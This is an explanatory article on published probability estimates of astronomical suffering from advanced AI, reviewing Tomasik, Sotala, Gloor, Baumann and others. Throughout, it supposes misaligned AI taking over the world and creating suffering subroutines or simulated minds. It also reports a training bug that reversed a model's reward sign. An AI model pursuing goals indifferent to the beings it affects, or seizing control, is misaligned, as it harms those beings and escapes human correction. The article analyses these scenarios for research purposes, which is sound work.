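# Estimates of the probability of astronomical suffering from advanced AI

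## What counts as astronomical suffering, and what an estimate measures

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Most writing on the subject deals with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which could make it possible to settle space and create enormous numbers of artificial minds, some of which might be able to suffer. *‘S-risks’*, a 2022 profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. Even fewer have published a probability. Their figures often describe different events, so one writer's high estimate need not conflict with another's low one.

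The discussion goes back to Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose main moral concern is extreme suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argued that space colonisation would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credited him with essentially coining the term in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) then called the Foundational Research Institute. Gloor and his colleague Kaj Sotala then published *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) in an academic journal, examining how an AI far more capable than humans might cause or prevent such outcomes. Tobias Baumann (2017) wrote a short introduction for newcomers, and in *New book on s-risks*, Baumann (2022) announced *Avoiding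 the Worst*, a book meant to provide the single comprehensive introduction that the subject lacked.

### Competing definitions

Sotala and Gloor require an outcome with "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than Earth has seen in its whole history. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, uses almost the same words. The outcome must contain many times the total suffering of every creature that has lived on Earth, which is, at least in principle, a fixed amount. Even industrial animal farming falls short. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, explains that suffering would have to exceed its current level by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to qualify.

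The philosopher Mat Rozas, reviewing Baumann's 2022 book in *Review of the book* (2023), finds this too restrictive and would count any future with substantial suffering. Rozas also objects to measuring by total suffering. If people filled the universe with wonderful lives, each including a few minutes of very mild discomfort, the total discomfort over enough lives would be astronomical, and this near-paradise would count as a grave s-risk. Sotala and Gloor's version excludes this case with the word "severe", but does not specify how bad suffering must be to count.

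The current version of Althaus and Gloor's essay, last edited in 2019, instead requires the suffering to be "significant relative to expected future suffering", by which they mean expected suffering that matters for present decisions. The threshold therefore depends on how much suffering the person applying it expects. Someone who expects 10^20 miserable lives in the future would count an event that adds 10^25 more as an s-risk, but someone who already expects 10^30 would consider the same event insignificant. This definition makes sense for setting priorities because it picks out the largest sources of suffering, but it is awkward for stating a probability because two forecasters with different expectations are no longer forecasting the same event.

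According to 80,000 Hours, people who talk about s-risks often use a narrower definition that covers only outcomes worse than human extinction, and the likelihood depends in large part on which definition one picks. A very populous future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth's past simply because many more individuals would be living varied lives, and many people would still think it worth having. To call a future worse than extinction, one must decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. People differ sharply on that, so two people can agree on every fact about the future and still report different probabilities. Supporters of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, will put more futures into the category than classical utilitarians, who weigh the two equally.

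### How the count changes the verdict

Sotala and Gloor split bad futures into three kinds, using a deliberately crude score that assigns +1 to a mostly happy life, −1 to a mostly unhappy one, and 0 to never existing. The table applies their categories to a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 miserable ones, figures from Althaus and Gloor.

| Outcome | Condition | Does the example qualify? |
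|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering outcome | At some time, part of the population suffers so badly that the total overwhelms all suffering in Earth's history | Yes |
| Net suffering outcome | At some time, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones | Only if the miserable beings form a majority at some moment |
| Pan-generational net suffering outcome | Over all lives ever lived, mostly unhappy ones outnumber mostly happy ones | No |

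Roughly 10^11 humans have ever lived, so the miserable beings would outnumber all of them by a factor of 10^14. (Including Earth's insects and other very small animals in the comparison would narrow the margin greatly.) But there would also be ten billion happy beings for every miserable one. This future therefore counts toward the probability of an astronomical suffering outcome but not toward the probability that unhappy lives will outnumber happy ones. If futures like this are likely, the two probabilities will differ greatly.

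How the middle row is classified depends on timing. If all the miserable beings lived in one early period, before most of the happy ones existed, that period would be a net suffering outcome even though history as a whole would not be. Sotala and Gloor expect that many value systems would accept such a period for the sake of more happy lives later.

Counting the individuals who suffer also ignores how intense their suffering is. Baumann reports Althaus's proposal to use two ratios: how much suffering the future will contain relative to happiness, and how heavily a person weighs suffering against happiness. In the example, the expected ratio, counted in lives, is 10^25 divided by 10^35, or one in ten billion. The future is then worse than an empty universe only for someone who thinks it takes more than ten billion happy lives to make up for one miserable life. But Sotala and Gloor describe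 a widespread intuition that no amount of happiness can counterbalance torture-level suffering, and anyone who accepts it will prefer the empty universe if any of the 10^25 suffer that badly.

### Overlap with existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His chart of risks has a column for "hellish" severity, one step beyond "terminal", but, as Sotala and Gloor point out, he listed no concrete outcome for a whole civilisation in it. Baumann gives an example for each combination of existential risk and risk of astronomical suffering.

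| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

Uncontrolled AI here means what most researchers call misaligned AI, a powerful system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It could end humanity's prospects and also create suffering minds in pursuing its goals, although it need not. A suffering subroutine is a process inside a larger computation that does useful work and can itself suffer. A thriving civilisation might run great numbers of these without losing any of its potential.

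Whether that last case is possible depends on what "potential" means. If humanity's potential is a future without severe suffering, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition, as Baumann acknowledges. In *S-risks*, a talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel (2017) presented s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks. The published notes add that someone might regard a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness as humanity's full potential. For that person, such a universe would be an s-risk but not an existential risk.

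One event can be both an existential catastrophe and an s-risk, so the two probabilities cannot simply be added. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an existential catastrophe is 20% and the probability of an s-risk is 3%, with 2 of those 3 percentage points coming from uncontrolled AI that is also an existential catastrophe. The probability of at least one is then 21%, not 23%. Extinction risk, the narrower risk that all humans die, can also overlap with s-risk. 80,000 Hours notes that an AI system could cause human extinction, continue to make technological progress and then do terrible things to animals or digital minds. A high probability of extinction therefore does not by itself imply a low probability of astronomical suffering.

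### Where the suffering would come from

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. Incidental s-risks are by-products of pursuing some other goal. For example, an AI might simulate vast numbers of people to predict human behaviour, without regard for whether they suffer. Bostrom calls such harm mind crime. Agential s-risks involve intent, as when one side in an escalating war threatens to bring about the worst possible outcome unless the other side yields. Natural s-risks arise without an agent, as with wild-animal suffering on many planets. If humans had brought the wildlife to those planets, Baumann would class the suffering as incidental. Baumann offers these scenarios as informed guesses and warns that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, so a probability estimate based on known scenarios could miss most of the danger.

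Suffering on this scale needs far more sufferers than Earth has held. In Rozas's summary of the 2022 book, Baumann names two developments that could supply them: space colonisation and artificial sentience (the capacity of a machine to have experiences, including suffering). Tomasik argues that the two matter so much together because life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that harvested more could run orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates of up to 10^25 minds around a single star and tens of millions of galaxies within humanity's eventual reach. At that density, all the miserable beings in the worked example would fit around one star, and the 10^35 happy ones would need ten billion stars, fewer than the Milky Way contains.

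AI is relevant to both developments because it might itself suffer, and because a superintelligent AI might provide the technology for colonising space, a link that Daniel makes explicit. Some s-risks could occur without AI, and Baumann's example is again the export of wild animals to other planets. But without artificial sentience, simulations and subroutines could not suffer, and they account for most of the largest numbers.

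Whether machines can suffer is unsettled. Baumann argues that several leading theories of consciousness allow it in principle, and supports this with a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with functionally equivalent chips. It is hard to say at what point sentience would disappear. The argument does not show which systems would be sentient, and Baumann concedes in the introduction that there is no reliable way to detect sentience, especially in systems very unlike human brains. The researcher Jacy Anthis (2021), in *My Answers to the Big Questions*, a list last updated in March 2026, gives a 67% probability that artificial consciousness will emerge as AI becomes more capable. Anthis is also 99% confident that no fact independent of anyone's stance settles which entities are conscious, so the 67% is partly a forecast of what people will come to mean by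 "conscious". Any estimate of s-risk from AI includes a guess about machine consciousness, usually unstated.

### What question a number answers

A published probability may refer to the chance that suffering rises, that it outweighs happiness, or that it reaches an astronomical scale. These outcomes don't always occur together. Suffering can rise in a future that is overwhelmingly happy. Unhappy lives could outnumber happy ones under a lasting tyranny confined to Earth, but the total suffering would be far below astronomical. A future with 10^25 miserable beings would contain an astronomical catastrophe even if happiness exceeded suffering by a wide margin.

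Probability estimates can depend heavily on what "net suffering" is taken to mean. In a 2015 exercise, *My beliefs*, Pablo Stafforini assigned probabilities to the propositions in Tomasik's published table of personal beliefs before looking at Tomasik's answers. He gave 1% to "Human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens," which he took to mean that suffering would outweigh happiness. Tomasik had given it 71%. Puzzled by the gap, Stafforini considered another reading, that colonisation would lead to more suffering than existed before, and gave that 99%.

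Tomasik had meant something close to this other reading. A note to the table on his website, Reducing Suffering, explains that an action causes net suffering if it causes more suffering than it prevents, without counting happiness. The proposition itself now includes this clarification. The apparent disagreement between Tomasik and Stafforini was largely over the meaning of "net", and on Tomasik's question Stafforini was, if anything, more pessimistic. By November 2020, Stafforini had raised the 1% to 10% in *My beliefs, updated*. None of these figures is a probability of an s-risk in Sotala and Gloor's sense, because none is tied to a minimum amount of suffering.

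All of them are also conditional on colonisation. In the 2015 list, Stafforini gave a 10% chance that Earth-originating intelligence will colonise the entire galaxy. If the 99% holds for colonisation on that scale, the chance of a galaxy-wide expansion that increases suffering is 0.99 × 0.10, or about 10%. Other estimates assume only that humanity survives, so they include futures in which nobody goes far from Earth.

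An estimate can also be conditional on misaligned AI, and how that changes the estimate depends on the forecaster's view of machine minds. Stafforini thought that an uncontrolled AI would probably lead to no suffering, whereas a human-controlled one would lead to some suffering and much more happiness. Tomasik expected a generally intelligent misaligned AI to experiment on sentient creatures and possibly to run suffering subroutines. Stafforini attributed the disagreement to different views of the nature of suffering, since Tomasik, unlike Stafforini, was willing to count the goal systems that such an AI might create as sentient.

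## Brian Tomasik's numerical estimates

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that humans or their descendants will cause more suffering than they prevent if they colonise space. His *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, the table of beliefs that Stafforini also filled in, gives 72%, up from 71% in 2015. The 70% estimate leaves out the possibility of a compromise in which people who prioritise reducing suffering would accept space colonisation in return for precautions against the worst outcomes.

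### The reasons behind the 70%

Tomasik looked for ways in which colonisation could reduce suffering and found that most had a counterpart that would increase it at least as much. Humans might send probes to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found alien life, most of it might resemble bacteria or plants, and environmentalists might want to leave it alone. Humans could also spread Earth's wildlife, which is known to include animals that suffer. More planets could probably support life than already have it, and small capsules of living matter would be easier to send than probes that can look after animals. Tomasik concedes that few people may want to spread wildlife. Making a planet habitable would also take thousands of years, and digital minds would probably arrive much sooner.

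The argument from stellar energy is stronger. Tomasik expects suffering to rise even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and humans were committed to helping them. Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Suppose a civilisation ended all suffering on one such planet and then used the star's whole output for computing. Total suffering would fall only if the computing produced less than a two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as nature had. That could happen if almost none of the computing involved sentient minds, so the argument depends on what the computers would run.

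Tomasik suggests several uses that could involve suffering. A civilisation curious about how common aliens are might simulate evolution on many planets, including all the animals that die in pain soon after birth. Rivals might simulate wars in detail to plan for them. Suffering subroutines might be useful to any advanced AI, whoever built it. Human-run simulations would also be more likely than alien ones to contain sentient minds, because people tend to simulate beings like themselves.

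Some people reply that humanity should survive, learn more and then decide whether to expand. Tomasik objects that this assumes future people will act well on what they learn. He thinks most people who discovered a huge new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

### What the figure leaves out

Tomasik's 70% estimate covers only suffering, and he thinks colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too. Asked whether suffering would exceed happiness as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them, he put the chance at slightly under 50%. He starts near 50% because it is unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more suffering or more happiness. Future societies might be altruistic or fairly equal, but a small elite might also rule a powerless majority, as has often happened.

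A probability near one half is compatible with unequal expected amounts of happiness and suffering. In another exchange, Tomasik accepted that expected happiness would be 2 to 50 times expected suffering if the two are weighed at the rates at which ordinary people trade one for the other. He described such a rate as accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life, which he considers absurd. By his own rates, expected suffering almost certainly exceeds expected happiness.

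Stafforini gave only a 1% chance that suffering would outweigh happiness, because he expected the people shaping the future to strongly prefer happiness and to have driven most other sentient species extinct. He later disowned both that estimate and his 99% estimate that suffering would increase. He replaced the 1% with 10%, which he considered fairly unlikely to change with further thought. Michael Dickens, who answered the same list of questions, gave 40%, and he also took the question to be whether suffering would outweigh happiness.

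Dickens's *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* lists 72%, 1% and 40% in one row, but Tomasik's 72% is an answer to a different question, so the table below separates the questions. By the time Dickens republished his own answers, he no longer entirely agreed with them.

| Question | Tomasik | Stafforini | Dickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will colonisation increase suffering? | 70–72% | 99%, later disowned | No figure |
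| Will colonisation bring more suffering than happiness? | Slightly under 50% | 1%, later 10% | 40% |
| Will Earth-originating intelligence colonise the entire galaxy? | 50% | 10%, later 15% | 20% |

Multiplying Tomasik's 72% by his 50% for colonising the galaxy does not give the probability of an s-risk. The figures cover different events, since the 72% applies to human-inspired colonisation of any extent, while the 50% requires colonisation of the whole galaxy and includes colonisation by a misaligned AI. Even if the events matched, the product, 36%, would be the probability of a galaxy-wide expansion that increases suffering, however slightly.

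The probability of an s-risk could also be higher than 36%. If colonists prevented 10^30 miserable alien lives and created 10^28 new miserable lives, Tomasik's measure would count this as a reduction in suffering, even though the new lives would contain far more suffering than all of Earth's history. An s-risk also does not require a whole galaxy, since a single star might support enough minds for one.

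Tomasik warns that most of the numbers in the table are "just quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions" and that only a few come from careful thought. A long essay supports the 72% estimate with reasons for thinking that suffering will probably rise, but it contains no calculation that yields 70% rather than, say, 60% or 85%.

### If aliens would colonise instead

Colonisation from Earth could reduce total suffering if aliens would otherwise take the same region of space and cause more. This possibility is one of the main reasons why Tomasik remains unsure whether colonisation would be harmful on balance. He works through an example in arbitrary units:

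- Colonisation guided by human values causes 0.5 units of suffering.
- Colonisation by a typical alien civilisation causes 1 unit.
- Colonisation from Earth by forces without human compassion, such as a misaligned AI, also causes 1 unit.

Let Q be the probability that uncompassionate forces win control on Earth, and P the probability that aliens would come if nobody from Earth colonised. Expected suffering is Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5 if Earth colonises, and P × 1 if it does not. Tomasik sets Q at 0.5, which he suspects is too low. This makes expected suffering 0.75 if Earth colonises, so colonisation from Earth is better only if P is greater than 0.75.

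Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. Nobody knows why humans see no sign of other civilisations (the Fermi paradox), and some step between dead matter and spacefaring life may almost always fail (the Great Filter). In his table, he also assigns 67% to the "rare Earth" explanation, which says that planets with complex life are very uncommon.

The threshold of 0.75 depends heavily on the inputs. If human-guided colonisation causes h times as much suffering as alien colonisation, the threshold is Q + h(1 − Q).

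| Suffering under human values, relative to aliens (h) | Q = 0.1 | Q = 0.5 | Q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Someone who thinks that humans are far kinder than aliens and very likely to stay in control would prefer that Earth colonises space first, as long as the chance of alien colonisation is at least 19%. Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than average, partly because parenting and trade encourage empathy, and partly because people tend to agree with their own society's morals. But human-run computations might contain more minds that humans would recognise as suffering. If this makes h greater than 1, the threshold also exceeds 1, and colonisation from Earth is worse even if aliens are certain to come.

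In a second version, Tomasik assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to their own misaligned AIs, and varies how much suffering such AIs cause. With Q at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5 if misaligned AIs cause no suffering and rises to about 0.95 if they cause ten times as much as ordinary aliens. In the second case, losing control would be so much worse than any other outcome that human kindness would make little difference.

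### Misaligned AI compared with human control

The standard example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik thinks such an AI could cause suffering even if it killed all biological life. He argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to be generally intelligent. Besides possibly experimenting on sentient creatures, it would need intelligent robots to design and maintain its mines, power plants and factories, and some of those robots might suffer.

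In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik also takes the opposite case seriously. Once the factories were running, simple machines could do most of the work by fixed routines, with few accidents or conflicts and little need for learning. The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, since humans seem to need it mainly for unfamiliar tasks, and Tomasik is sympathetic to the general idea. Human values may require computation that never stops, such as simulations of good lives, while a finished paperclip needs no further computation.

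Tomasik compared the two futures using scores that he calls "made-up". Negative scores stand for suffering caused and positive ones for suffering prevented. The last row shows the totals.

| Source | Misaligned AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Preserved wildlife | – | −0.2 |
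| Simulations of nature by environmentalists | – | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Human empathy improves some of the scores, but people are more likely than a typical AI to want vast numbers of conscious simulations. Some of these might contain horrors, such as video games with conscious monsters to kill. By these estimates, the human-inspired future is about 9% worse, but that gap is far too small to mean much because the estimates have what Tomasik calls "huge error bars".

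Changing a single entry can reverse the order of the totals. If simulations that people value for their own sake contained no suffering, the human-inspired total would improve to −128.2, much better than the AI's −210. If the AI instead had a goal such as eliminating cancer, it might try to shrink the universe. Tomasik suggests that its entry of −100 could become +50, bringing its total to −60. He guesses that such minimising goals are less common than maximising ones.

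This near-tie fits Tomasik's table, where he gives 52% to the proposition that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. The 52% is his confidence in that comparison, not the probability that a human-controlled future would be safe or that either kind of AI would cause an s-risk. In an older version of the table, he gave 65% to a similar proposition about what he would believe after ten more years of thought. Stafforini gave that older proposition 5%, and kept the figure in 2020.

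### Near misses

None of the scores above covers a near miss, in which an attempt to give an AI human values almost succeeds but contains an error that makes the outcome worse than if no one had tried. Tomasik's simplest example is a reversed sign. An AI's makers give it a perfect description, V, of everything humans value and instruct it to maximise V. A cosmic ray or a programming mistake changes V to −V, and the AI tries to produce whatever humans consider worst. Tomasik hopes that this example is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could check each other's work for programming mistakes.

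The mistake has already happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a paper from OpenAI, describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Researchers introduced it while rewriting the code they used to train a language model to write "positive and happy" continuations of short passages. Human raters chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and training rewarded the language model for text the raters would probably like. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from natural language.

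Reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it was trained to get the lowest ratings. Raters were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

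The incident shows that a system with a sign error can competently pursue the opposite of what its makers want. But it was very far from astronomical suffering. The model wrote passages of about 16 to 24 tokens (words or parts of words), could not resist correction, and created no minds that could suffer. One incident is also too little evidence to estimate how often such bugs occur, let alone how often they would go undetected by the checks on a far more powerful system.

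Even a very rare reversal might matter to someone deciding whether to give an AI a concern for suffering. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future would by default contain one millionth of the suffering that an AI could possibly create. If that maximum is set to 1, a successful attempt to make the AI oppose suffering could remove at most 10^-6, while a reversed attempt would raise suffering to 1. If a reversal has probability p, the expected benefit is at most (1 − p) × 10^-6 and the expected harm is p × (1 − 10^-6). The harm is larger whenever p exceeds one in a million.

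That threshold equals the assumed default level of suffering, so a default of one thousandth would raise it to one in a thousand. It is not an estimate of how likely a reversal is, and Tomasik gives none. The default must also exclude futures with reversed AIs, since otherwise a reversal more likely than one in a million would by itself push expected suffering above the default. The calculation further assumes that success removes all suffering and that, without the added concern, a reversal would do no extra harm. The last assumption is doubtful because, as Tomasik points out, classical utilitarians and people who care only about suffering agree on the worst possible outcome, so reversing either set of values would lead to the same outcome.

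Tomasik considers a second kind of near miss slightly more realistic. In it, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but the AI gets the design of the beings' minds slightly wrong, perhaps by leaving out detail to save computing power. The beings might suffer from severe depression, anxiety or other mental disorders. Each mind would suffer much less than after a sign reversal, because the AI would not be trying to cause suffering.

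Both kinds of error require an AI whose goals come close to human values. Tomasik therefore expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as people put more work into alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. With no such work, an AI might make something like paperclips and have no reason to create humanlike minds, while perfect alignment would leave no error. Tomasik suggests the danger may be greatest in between, when an AI's goals are roughly right but humans cannot correct the remaining mistakes. He does not put numbers on this curve or say which side of the peak current research is on, so more alignment work could raise or lower the risk of a near miss. He thinks research aimed specifically at avoiding near misses would probably do more good than changing the total amount of alignment work.

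Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes, though he has no firm opinion. An AI that had absorbed most human values might at least avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid simulating tortured animals if the results were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than a well-aligned AI would. But a sign reversal could be so terrible that near misses would be the larger danger even if it were very unlikely.

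## The case by Althaus, Gloor and Baumann that the probability is not negligible

Tomasik's figures concern whether space colonisation would raise suffering at all. Althaus, Gloor and Baumann ask whether suffering could reach an astronomical scale, and they describe the probability in words instead of numbers. Althaus and Gloor call it "significant", though difficult to assess. Sotala and Gloor go further and describe s-risks as comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. In the 2017 talk, Daniel claimed that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk". Baumann makes the weakest claim, which is that anyone who dismisses s-risks must be highly confident that their probability is negligible, and that this confidence is hard to justify. In the 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann concentrates on s-risks that are realistic and avoidable, and argues,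 without needing an exact probability, that there are strong reasons to make reducing them a top priority.

People could call the probability of an s-risk "not negligible" whether they put it at 10% or at one in ten thousand. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* uses the term to mean too likely to ignore. The essay starts from Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises an infinite reward. People can refuse by treating extremely small probabilities as zero, but any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, seems arbitrary.

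The claims of comparability are stronger but have little support. Daniel argues that s-risks require no technology that researchers on AI risk do not already discuss, so the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks. But most of his examples require machines that can suffer, whereas a misaligned AI could kill everyone even if machines cannot suffer. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018), Sotala was asked whether anyone had formally compared the conditions that lead to s-risks and to existential risks. He replied, "I am not aware of anyone having done such an analysis". The nearest work he knew of was Seth Baum's fault trees, which are diagrams of the events that would have to combine to cause a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Sotala also considered it impossible to give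 probability estimates for s-risks.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Althaus and Gloor, has since been more cautious. According to its *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. This comparison covers only the worst cases, so it does not strictly contradict the 2017 claims.

### The argument from many pathways

Althaus and Gloor rely mainly on the number of ways astronomical suffering could come about. If a powerful AI lacked compassion, one course of action that served its goals and caused vast suffering would be enough. Each scenario may be improbable, but they think the probability that at least one occurs "may be fairly high". They add that people tend to misjudge such probabilities. Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter reported in 1993 that people sometimes rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone, although it is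 always at least as likely.

The strength of the argument depends on how the pathways are related. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% probability.

| Relation between the ten pathways | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 9.6% |
| All need one precondition with a probability of 20%, and each has a 5% chance if it holds | 8.0% |
| All need one precondition with a probability of 2%, and each has a 50% chance if it holds | 2.0% |
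| They always occur together | 1.0% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.99^10, and the second is 0.2 × (1 − 0.95^10). A shared precondition reduces the total only slightly if it is fairly likely, but the total can never exceed the precondition's probability.

In *Non-Negligible*, the Center for Reducing Suffering describes the pathways as independent because a proof that digital minds are impossible would not directly address animal exploitation or authoritarian rule. This shows that not all the pathways depend on digital minds, but they share other preconditions. Civilisation must survive and acquire far more powerful technology, and farming or tyranny would have to spread well beyond Earth to cause astronomical suffering. Suffering subroutines and harmful simulations both require artificial sentience. Nearly every pathway also requires that nobody is both able and willing to stop it, so a compassionate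 superintelligence in firm control could prevent most of them at once.

The argument also needs a minimum probability for each pathway. Ten independent pathways with a probability of one in a million each give a total of only one in 100,000, and it would take about 10,000 of them to reach 1%. If the most likely pathway had a probability of 1% and each further one were a tenth as likely as the one before, the total would stay below 1.2% however many were added. The argument therefore needs some reason other than the number of pathways to think that at least a few are reasonably likely.

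### Precedents, unknown scenarios and optimism

One such reason comes from history. Factory farming arose because it was a cheap way to produce meat, not because anyone wanted animals to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that the number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. Sotala and Gloor add that better ships enabled the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Althaus and Gloor also point to evolution, which is not guided by the welfare of wild animals and has produced vast suffering among them.

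These precedents make the mechanism credible, but they do not show how often it would operate in a civilisation with much better technology. The search for efficiency can also reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the writer Ben West, who argues that people are "not evil, just lazy" and would abandon factory farming if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. Baumann accepts that this argument has some merit, but replies that the most efficient solution to a future problem might again involve suffering, and that efficiency would not prevent suffering caused by malice or escalating conflict.

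Bostrom considered a future in which most minds are digital copies of human brains that work constantly, and pointed out that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's optimism holds only if economic pressure happens to favour well-being.

Baumann also argues that unforeseen scenarios may make up a significant fraction of all s-risks. Allowing for them is reasonable, since someone writing in 1800 could not have described factory farming in any detail. But nobody can say how much probability to assign them, and there may also be unforeseen ways to prevent suffering.

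Althaus and Gloor suspect that people underestimate the probability for psychological reasons. People tend to overestimate the chance of good events, and many avoid thinking about enormous suffering because it is so unpleasant. Daniel adds that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they underrate anything unprecedented. These biases are a reason to distrust quick dismissals of the risk, but they are not enough to determine its probability. The bias against unprecedented events would also lead people to underrate the chance of a utopia, and people who choose to work on s-risks may be unusually inclined to find them likely.

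### The dispute over a million to one

Althaus and Gloor report that notable members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, privately estimated that the future will contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too confident, because the ratio falls sharply when the estimate allows for the chance that its model is wrong.

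Suppose someone is 99.9% sure of a model in which happiness exceeds suffering by a million to one. Suppose also that if the model is wrong, happiness and suffering are equal and the total amount of experience is unchanged. Expected happiness then exceeds expected suffering by only about 2,000 to one. To keep that ratio above 500,000 to one, the chance that the model is wrong would have to be less than about two in a million.

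That result depends on what happens if the model is wrong. The ratio would fall less if the alternative were also mostly happy, or if bad futures were much smaller than good ones. Althaus and Gloor concede that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering and that the ratio is "plausibly quite a bit larger" than one, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They think a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of happiness account for most of the expected happiness, so the median future is less likely to be good than the ratio suggests.

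The ratio is also a poor guide to the probability of an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk has ten billion happy beings for every miserable one, so a person could accept a ratio of a million to one and still be nearly certain that an s-risk will occur. Baumann makes the related point that happiness may well grow relative to suffering, but it is unclear whether total suffering will rise or fall. The dispute matters more for deciding whether the future is worth having than for estimating how likely astronomical suffering is.

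### How an indifferent AI could cause suffering

Althaus and Gloor worry mainly that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to suffering. Such an AI would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. Sotala and Gloor describe two ways it might benefit from doing so.

An advanced AI might build subroutines or worker robots that can suffer. Pain guides animals away from damage, and its evolution suggests that it may be the simplest way to do this. An AI that needed flexible workers might arrive at the same solution. Humans also evolved empathy, which restrains them somewhat, but an AI without rivals would not need it.

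Sotala and Gloor suggest that such workers might have bad experiences without good ones. They extrapolate a long way from the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that, in humans, negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration that build skills, friendships and other resources. An AI in full control might benefit from workers that react to problems but gain little from workers that accumulate resources of their own.

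The other route is mind crime, in which an AI runs simulations containing minds that suffer. It might simulate people to study their psychology, or simulate the evolution of life on Earth, which could repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

Both routes require that machines can suffer and that the most useful designs involve suffering. Sotala doubts that they always would. In the 2018 interview, he described pain asymbolia, a condition in which people still feel pain but do not mind it. If a signal can serve the same function as pain without distress, an efficient AI might have no reason to create the distress. Mind crime also requires simulations detailed enough to be conscious, and an AI might predict people well enough with much cruder models.

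The number of sufferers depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer, which is unsettled. Tomasik is open to the view that any negative feedback involves some suffering, in which case an AI could hardly avoid creating it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed that suffering needs a particular kind of self-model, which would make it much rarer.

Althaus and Gloor acknowledge that an indifferent AI could also create happy subroutines. They reply that human values are complex, so matter can be arranged in fewer ways that people value than ways that are bad. Their example is a mind that appears by chance and feels intense happiness for a few seconds. Many people would not care much about it, because the happiness is not connected to a life. Their argument is about what people value, and a classical utilitarian would count those seconds in full. It is also irrelevant to whether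 happy minds would be rarer than suffering ones.

Even an AI that cares about others could cause these outcomes. Sotala and Gloor describe one that cares only about humans and ignores its subroutines. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives, and a classical utilitarian AI that accepted this figure might use suffering robots if designing better ones took longer. People could also cause suffering themselves if an AI gave everyone a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. If one in a million of eight billion people were a sadist, sadists would rule 8,000 of these territories.

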